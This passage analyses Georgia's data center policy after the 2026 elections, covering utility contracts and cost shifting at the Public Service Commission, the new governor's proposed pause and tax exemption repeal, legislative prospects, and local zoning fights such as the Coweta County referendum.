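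How much a rate increase brings in depends on how much power the data center uses. If the commission raises the regular rate by 10 percent, a data center with a minimum bill of $10 million a month that now uses $12 million worth of power would pay $13.2 million. One with the same minimum that uses only $7 million worth would still pay $10 million, because its use would come to $7.7 million at the new rate, and other customers would gain nothing. Higher rates therefore bring in more from data centers that use a lot of power. For those that use less than they reserved, the minimum bill matters more, and the commission can improve that only in future contracts.

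The Democrats could also change how the PSC reviews those contracts. At present, a contract can take effect without a vote if the staff don't object. Three commissioners could require a public vote on every large contract, although that would slow deals and Georgia Power would probably oppose it.

Georgia Power says its contracts are trade secrets, but the commission could reject that claim for some of the terms and require the company to disclose them. The safest terms to start with would be the length of a contract, the method for calculating the minimum bill and the payment for leaving early, because none of them reveals the price, which the company has the best reason to keep secret. A broader order would be more useful to critics but more likely to be challenged in court.

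### Dividing the cost in 2028

95.5 WSB reported that Hubbard wants data centers to be "fully covering their incremental costs," meaning the additional costs of serving them. Georgia Power says data centers already cover these costs. In the 2028 rate case, the commissioners can decide what counts as an additional cost and who pays it.

Customers on the regular fuel charge, including households, buy about 72 million megawatt-hours a year. By a rough calculation, if the PSC moved $100 million a year in costs from those customers to data centers and spread the savings evenly, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $1.40 a month. Undoing the whole $43 monthly increase since 2022 this way would take about $3.1 billion a year, roughly 40 percent of what Georgia Power collected through base rates in 2024. The commissioners could plausibly lower monthly bills by a few dollars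 by charging data centers more, but they could not return bills to 2022 levels that way.

The new officials also can't just cut Georgia Power's revenue, because courts require rates that give it a chance to earn a fair return. But they can refuse to charge customers for imprudent spending, set the return at the low end of what is reasonable, or move costs between groups of customers. Their ability to move costs onto large new customers is limited because Georgia law lets those customers choose their electricity supplier. A developer that finds Georgia Power too expensive may go to a cooperative, whose rates the PSC doesn't set.

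Kristin Phillips, an Emory University scholar who studies the PSC and the burden of energy costs, told Grist that Georgians may not see "immediate effects on our wallets" but could expect an immediate change in the kinds of decisions the commission makes. Womack, Southern Company's chief executive, told investors that the company's record on rate freezes and shared benefits would stand up well with the new commissioners. The two views are compatible. The freeze protects Georgia Power from a quick cut in base rates and households from an increase, so Womack's prediction won't really be tested until the freeze ends.

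### The governor's pause

On December 6, 2026, Bottoms spoke to legislators of both parties at a training conference in Athens. She promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would urge lawmakers to repeal the state sales tax exemption on data center equipment (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*). She did not mention the statewide pause on construction that she had promised during the campaign, but her aides said she was still committed to it.

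The pause officially remains part of Bottoms's plan, but it is unclear how she would carry it out. Local governments do most of the permitting and zoning. Some developers have already won approvals, negotiated tax breaks and spent heavily, and they could fight an order to stop. Bluestein and colleagues reported that, after the election, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland questioned whether a governor could impose a statewide moratorium by executive action alone. Its lawyers thought a temporary or narrower pause was possible, especially if Bottoms could get the legislature to agree on protecting resources or ratepayers.

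Bottoms might be able to impose a narrower pause through the permits that the state issues. Large data centers may need state approval for emissions from their backup generators, or for taking a lot of water from a river or aquifer. Bottoms could tell agencies to study the combined effect of many projects before issuing more permits. But agencies have to follow the criteria in the law, and a developer who met those criteria could challenge a delay. The pause also wouldn't affect projects that need no new state permit.

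During the campaign, Bottoms said her proposal was "not out of line" with what leaders elsewhere were proposing, Bunch reported. Governors from Texas to Pennsylvania were slowing data center development by August, according to Bluestein. Their actions make her proposal less radical than Kemp suggested, but they don't establish what Georgia law allows.

WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026) quotes Edwards as saying a moratorium should last "longer than a year." She can argue for one, but a seat on the PSC gives her no power over land use. The same broadcast included Todd Pownall, who lives in Dallas, northwest of Atlanta, and was upset about a large data center approved behind his house. Edwards can't reverse that approval. At most, she could vote against power plants or contracts needed to serve such projects.

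A badly designed pause could raise power bills. Georgia Power is already building plants for data centers, and if a pause kept some of those data centers from opening, households could have to cover part of the plants' cost. Minimum bills would protect households only where the contracts require data centers to pay regardless of the reason for the delay. Bottoms could avoid most of this risk by exempting projects that already have power contracts, but that would exempt much of the construction that angered voters. A pause on the rest would mainly reduce the need for plants that the PSC hasn't approved yet.

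### The tax break

Bottoms has more direct authority over incentives her own agencies negotiate than over the sales tax exemption. The exemption is part of the state code, so she probably can't suspend it by order, and her plan to ask lawmakers for a repeal suggests she knows this. It is unclear which incentives the order would cover. She also has little control over property tax breaks, which local authorities grant.

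The exemption is valuable because servers are expensive and companies replace them every few years. Georgia's state sales tax is 4 percent, so a company that bought $10 billion of qualifying equipment would save $400 million, plus any local sales tax that the exemption covers.

In 2024, Kemp vetoed House Bill 1192, which would have paused the exemption for two years while the state studied the effect of data centers on the grid, according to *Freeze Study Regulate Repeat* (2026), the law firm Thompson Hine's guide for developers. Republicans blocked further attempts to pause the exemption in 2025 and 2026.

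A state audit supports much of the case for repeal. The auditors found that about 70 percent of data center investment in Georgia would probably have come without the tax break, Georgia Recorder reported, because of the state's fiber networks, reliable utilities and low risk of natural disasters. A data center employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction but typically fewer than 50 once it is running. The auditors put permanent data center jobs statewide at just under 1,900 in 2025.

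If the 70 percent applied to the $2.5 billion that the state expected to forgo in 2026, about $1.75 billion would have gone to projects that were coming anyway. A full repeal might raise roughly that much in a similar year, since the other projects might leave and pay nothing. The real figure could be much lower. The audit projected that the state would lose $800 million a year by 2030, less than a third of the newer estimate for 2026, so the two estimates may not measure the same thing. Lawmakers might also let projects under construction keep the exemption.

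Even so, the state's finances may make repealing the exemption more attractive. Georgia faces a $1.3 billion shortfall in its current budget after steep income tax cuts, and its reserves have fallen from about $16.5 billion to $8.7 billion in two years, according to *Keisha Lance Bottoms pledges ‘meaningful steps’ despite budget challenges* (Wickert, 2026). Bottoms's promises on Medicaid, pre-kindergarten and other programs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Repeal would help pay for them without raising a tax that most voters notice.

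Pausing the tax incentives for data centers would help the state budget more than power bills, because the money would go to the state treasury and not to Georgia Power's customers. Bottoms said that a pause would "protect Georgia taxpayers and ratepayers." The claim about taxpayers is easier to defend. Ratepayers would benefit if fewer data centers meant fewer new power plants, but they could lose if the tax drove away data centers that would have bought power from plants already under construction.

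### A divided legislature

The new legislature convenes on January 11, 2027. Bills from the last session expired with it, so supporters of any failed proposal have to start again.

Roughly 20 data center measures died in the legislature in 2026, Axios reported. They included moratoriums proposed by two Democratic representatives, Ruwa Romman (House Bill 1012) and Derrick Jackson. House Bill 1063 and Chuck Hufstetler's Senate Bill 34, which had already failed in 2025, also died. Both were meant to prevent cost shifting. Judy Mullis, who was fighting a data center near Newnan, told the Associated Press that lawmakers had "failed us" (Newsday).

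Democrats have a narrow House majority, and Bottoms's election removes the threat of a veto like Kemp's, so the Senate is the main remaining obstacle to a bill. If Senate Democrats stay united, they may need only one or two Republican votes to pass it, but Republican leaders can keep it from reaching the floor. Josh McLaurin, the incoming Democratic lieutenant governor, will preside over the chamber, though its Republican majority can decide how much power that gives him.

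Hufstetler could be the most important Republican in these negotiations. He chairs the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, and he wrote the cost-shifting bill that his party's leaders let die. After the Athens speech, he told Wickert that Bottoms seemed to be "trying to be bipartisan" and that he hoped it would continue, but these remarks don't commit him to supporting repeal or a pause.

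A law against cost shifting looks like the most likely compromise, since large majorities of both parties' voters appear to agree with the principle. *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia*, published by the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank, explains that future commissioners could not weaken a law as they could a PSC rule, but they would have less freedom to adjust rates as forecasts and local conditions changed.

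Republicans may find a statute more appealing now that Democrats run the commission, because it would also limit what those commissioners can do. A statute that says only that households must not pay data centers' costs would leave the PSC to decide which costs those are, which is the main point in dispute. One that specified a formula would settle more, but the formula could become outdated, or a well-connected industry could help write it.

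### Cities and counties

Local governments have the clearest power to stop a project, and they have kept using it. Lovejoy, a small city south of Atlanta, considered a $1 billion data center proposed in late 2025. The developer withdrew it after a backlash, and in October 2026 the city changed its zoning code to ban new data centers (Hansen, 2026, *How one Georgia city went from considering a data center to banning*).

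Coweta County commissioners narrowly approved rezoning for Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus of nine buildings, earlier in 2026. Residents who opposed it then collected more than 11,000 signatures, and a probate judge set a special election for January 12, 2027, as Hansen (2026) reported in *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*. Voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and whether to ban all other data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the county.

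Coweta County voters will be the first Georgians to vote directly on data center policy. The result may be better evidence of their views on data centers than anything on the November ballot, although turnout for a January election could be low and unrepresentative. The vote may not settle the matter, because the county said it expected legal challenges. Few other places may be able to copy the method because it requires so many signatures.

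Zoning protects neighbors from noise and traffic but has little effect on power bills, because Georgia Power charges the same rates across its territory. If Coweta keeps Project Sail out and the developer builds it in another county that the company serves, Coweta households will still see any increase or decrease in rates that it causes. A local ban lowers statewide power demand only if the project leaves Georgia Power's system or never gets built.

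Some local governments are also still approving data centers. On November 17, two weeks after the election, Effingham County commissioners approved a preliminary site plan for OpenAI's campus while protesters held signs outside.

### How the industry has responded

There is no clear sign so far that the election has changed developers' plans in Georgia. OpenAI's project has moved forward. Project Sail's developer, Atlas Development, and Prologis, which intends to use the campus, did not respond when Hansen asked them about the referendum, but that isn't evidence that they are leaving. Georgia Power congratulated Hubbard and Edwards and said it looked forward to working with them.

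The industry has changed its tone somewhat. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued that data centers could help with affordability by bringing high-paying jobs and property tax revenue, but conceded that companies needed to do "more to develop that trust with local communities."

Investors seemed more nervous than developers. Hansen described anxiety after the midterms about companies tied to AI and the debt they were taking on to build data centers. Those worries were national and had several causes, so Bottoms or the PSC would not necessarily be responsible if a project in Georgia were canceled. A developer who can't borrow cheaply may drop a site that state officials would have approved.
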